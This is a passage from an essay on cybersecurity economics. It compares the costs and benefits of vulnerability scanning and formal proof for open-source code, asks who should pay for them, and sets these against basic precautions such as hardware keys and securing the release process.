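The library's losses, for example, are 2 flaws × 38 weeks × $10,000 × 5 years.

Scanning costs 25 cents per line each year, including checking reports and writing fixes, and finds half the flaws before attackers do. But attackers learn from published fixes. If they attack everyone who has not yet installed a fix, scanning prevents only the eight weeks of secret attacks that would otherwise have come first.

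Proof costs $10 per line, plus $10 for each line that changes. It rules out 60% of the flaws, slightly less than memory errors' share, because it won't cover some of the code. Fixes for the bugs found during the proof ship in one release, after which attackers have one last period to exploit users who are slow to install it.

| Over five years | Small library | Large application |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided by scanning | $400,000 | $8 million |
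| Cost of scanning | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| Net gain from scanning | $375,000 | $5.5 million |
| Losses avoided by proof | $1.98 million | $10.8 million |
| Cost of proof | $250,000 | $50 million |
| Net gain from proof | $1.73 million | −$39.2 million |

The funder should prove the library and scan the application. Also scanning the library for the 40% of flaws that the proof doesn't rule out would add about $135,000.

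The result depends on how quickly users patch as well as on size. If users take w weeks to install a fix, the library's net gain from proof is $230,000 + $50,000 × w, while the gain from scanning stays at $375,000. Proof is therefore the better choice if users take more than about three weeks, and scanning is better if they patch faster. The organizations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days, or about six weeks, to fix flaws that attackers were already using.

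The estimate for scanning rests on a pessimistic assumption about how many fixes attackers turn into exploits. If they exploit only half, scanning the library gains $1.13 million and proving it gains $1.88 million, so proving is still the better choice.

The price of proof has more room to fall. For the library, proof beats scanning if it costs up to about $64 per line. At seL4's $460 per line, it would have been a bad investment, even if all that work had gone into ruling out the same flaws. For the application, the price would have to fall to about $1 per line. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* makes a similar distinction for funders. It treats widely used code of under 200,000 lines as the safer bet, if there is a plan to get people to adopt the verified version, and programs of more than a million lines as a gamble.

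### Who pays for the library

Volunteer maintainers, who bear little of the loss, have no financial reason to spend $250,000 on a proof. A user who bears more than about an eighth of the losses would gain by paying for the proof alone. But if 1,000 companies share the losses equally, the proof saves each of them only $1,980, so none will pay the full price. They would all gain by paying $250 each, but each would gain slightly more by letting the others pay.

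AI companies currently cover part of the cost. Anthropic offers open-source projects regular free scans with its strongest models (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). That removes the computing bill, but maintainers mostly need money for the hours they spend on reports and releases.

Governments have a better reason to pay, since the public bears much of the damage. Germany already funds the maintenance of open-source libraries through its Sovereign Tech Agency. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act instead puts a duty on companies that sell digital products in the EU. From December 2027, they must take care over the components they build in, including free ones. If sellers are responsible for a library's flaws, they have more reason to help pay for a proof.

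Whoever pays should also budget for upkeep, which is $10,000 a year in the example. Few maintainers can read Rocq, and a proof that nobody updates no longer covers the program once the code changes. Agents can make most repairs overnight, but someone has to run the agents and check whether any change to the specification has weakened it.

### Keys and suppliers first

Many organizations should spend their next dollar on something other than proof. Infrastructure compromises caused 76% of the losses that TRM Labs counted in the first half of 2026. Runtime Verification points out that KelpDAO's audited contracts worked as specified during the theft, so better proofs of them would not have prevented it.

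The basic precautions are also cheap. Two hardware login keys for each of 500 employees, at $50 per key, cost $50,000, the same as one year of the library's proof. The delay that Martin suggests before installing new library versions costs almost nothing, provided the company makes an exception for urgent security fixes. Requiring a second person to approve large payments and software releases takes some time. These precautions might not have stopped the $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026, because the attackers worked through the computers of people with legitimate access, but a second approval on a separate device might have made it harder.

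The argument for proof is weaker outside finance. In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, more than any other cause. But an ordinary company mostly runs other people's software, so it can reduce this risk by patching faster and taking neglected servers off the internet. Proof makes more sense for whoever builds or funds the shared components.

Even they should protect their release process before paying for proofs. In May 2026 Runtime Verification wrote about a compromise of TanStack's packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript libraries. An attacker who can publish a false release can replace a verified library with any code they like. A proof about machine code helps somewhat because it applies to one exact file, and users can check that the file they installed has the same digital fingerprint. But many users compile libraries themselves and get a different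 file, and the published fingerprint is only as trustworthy as the publisher's keys.
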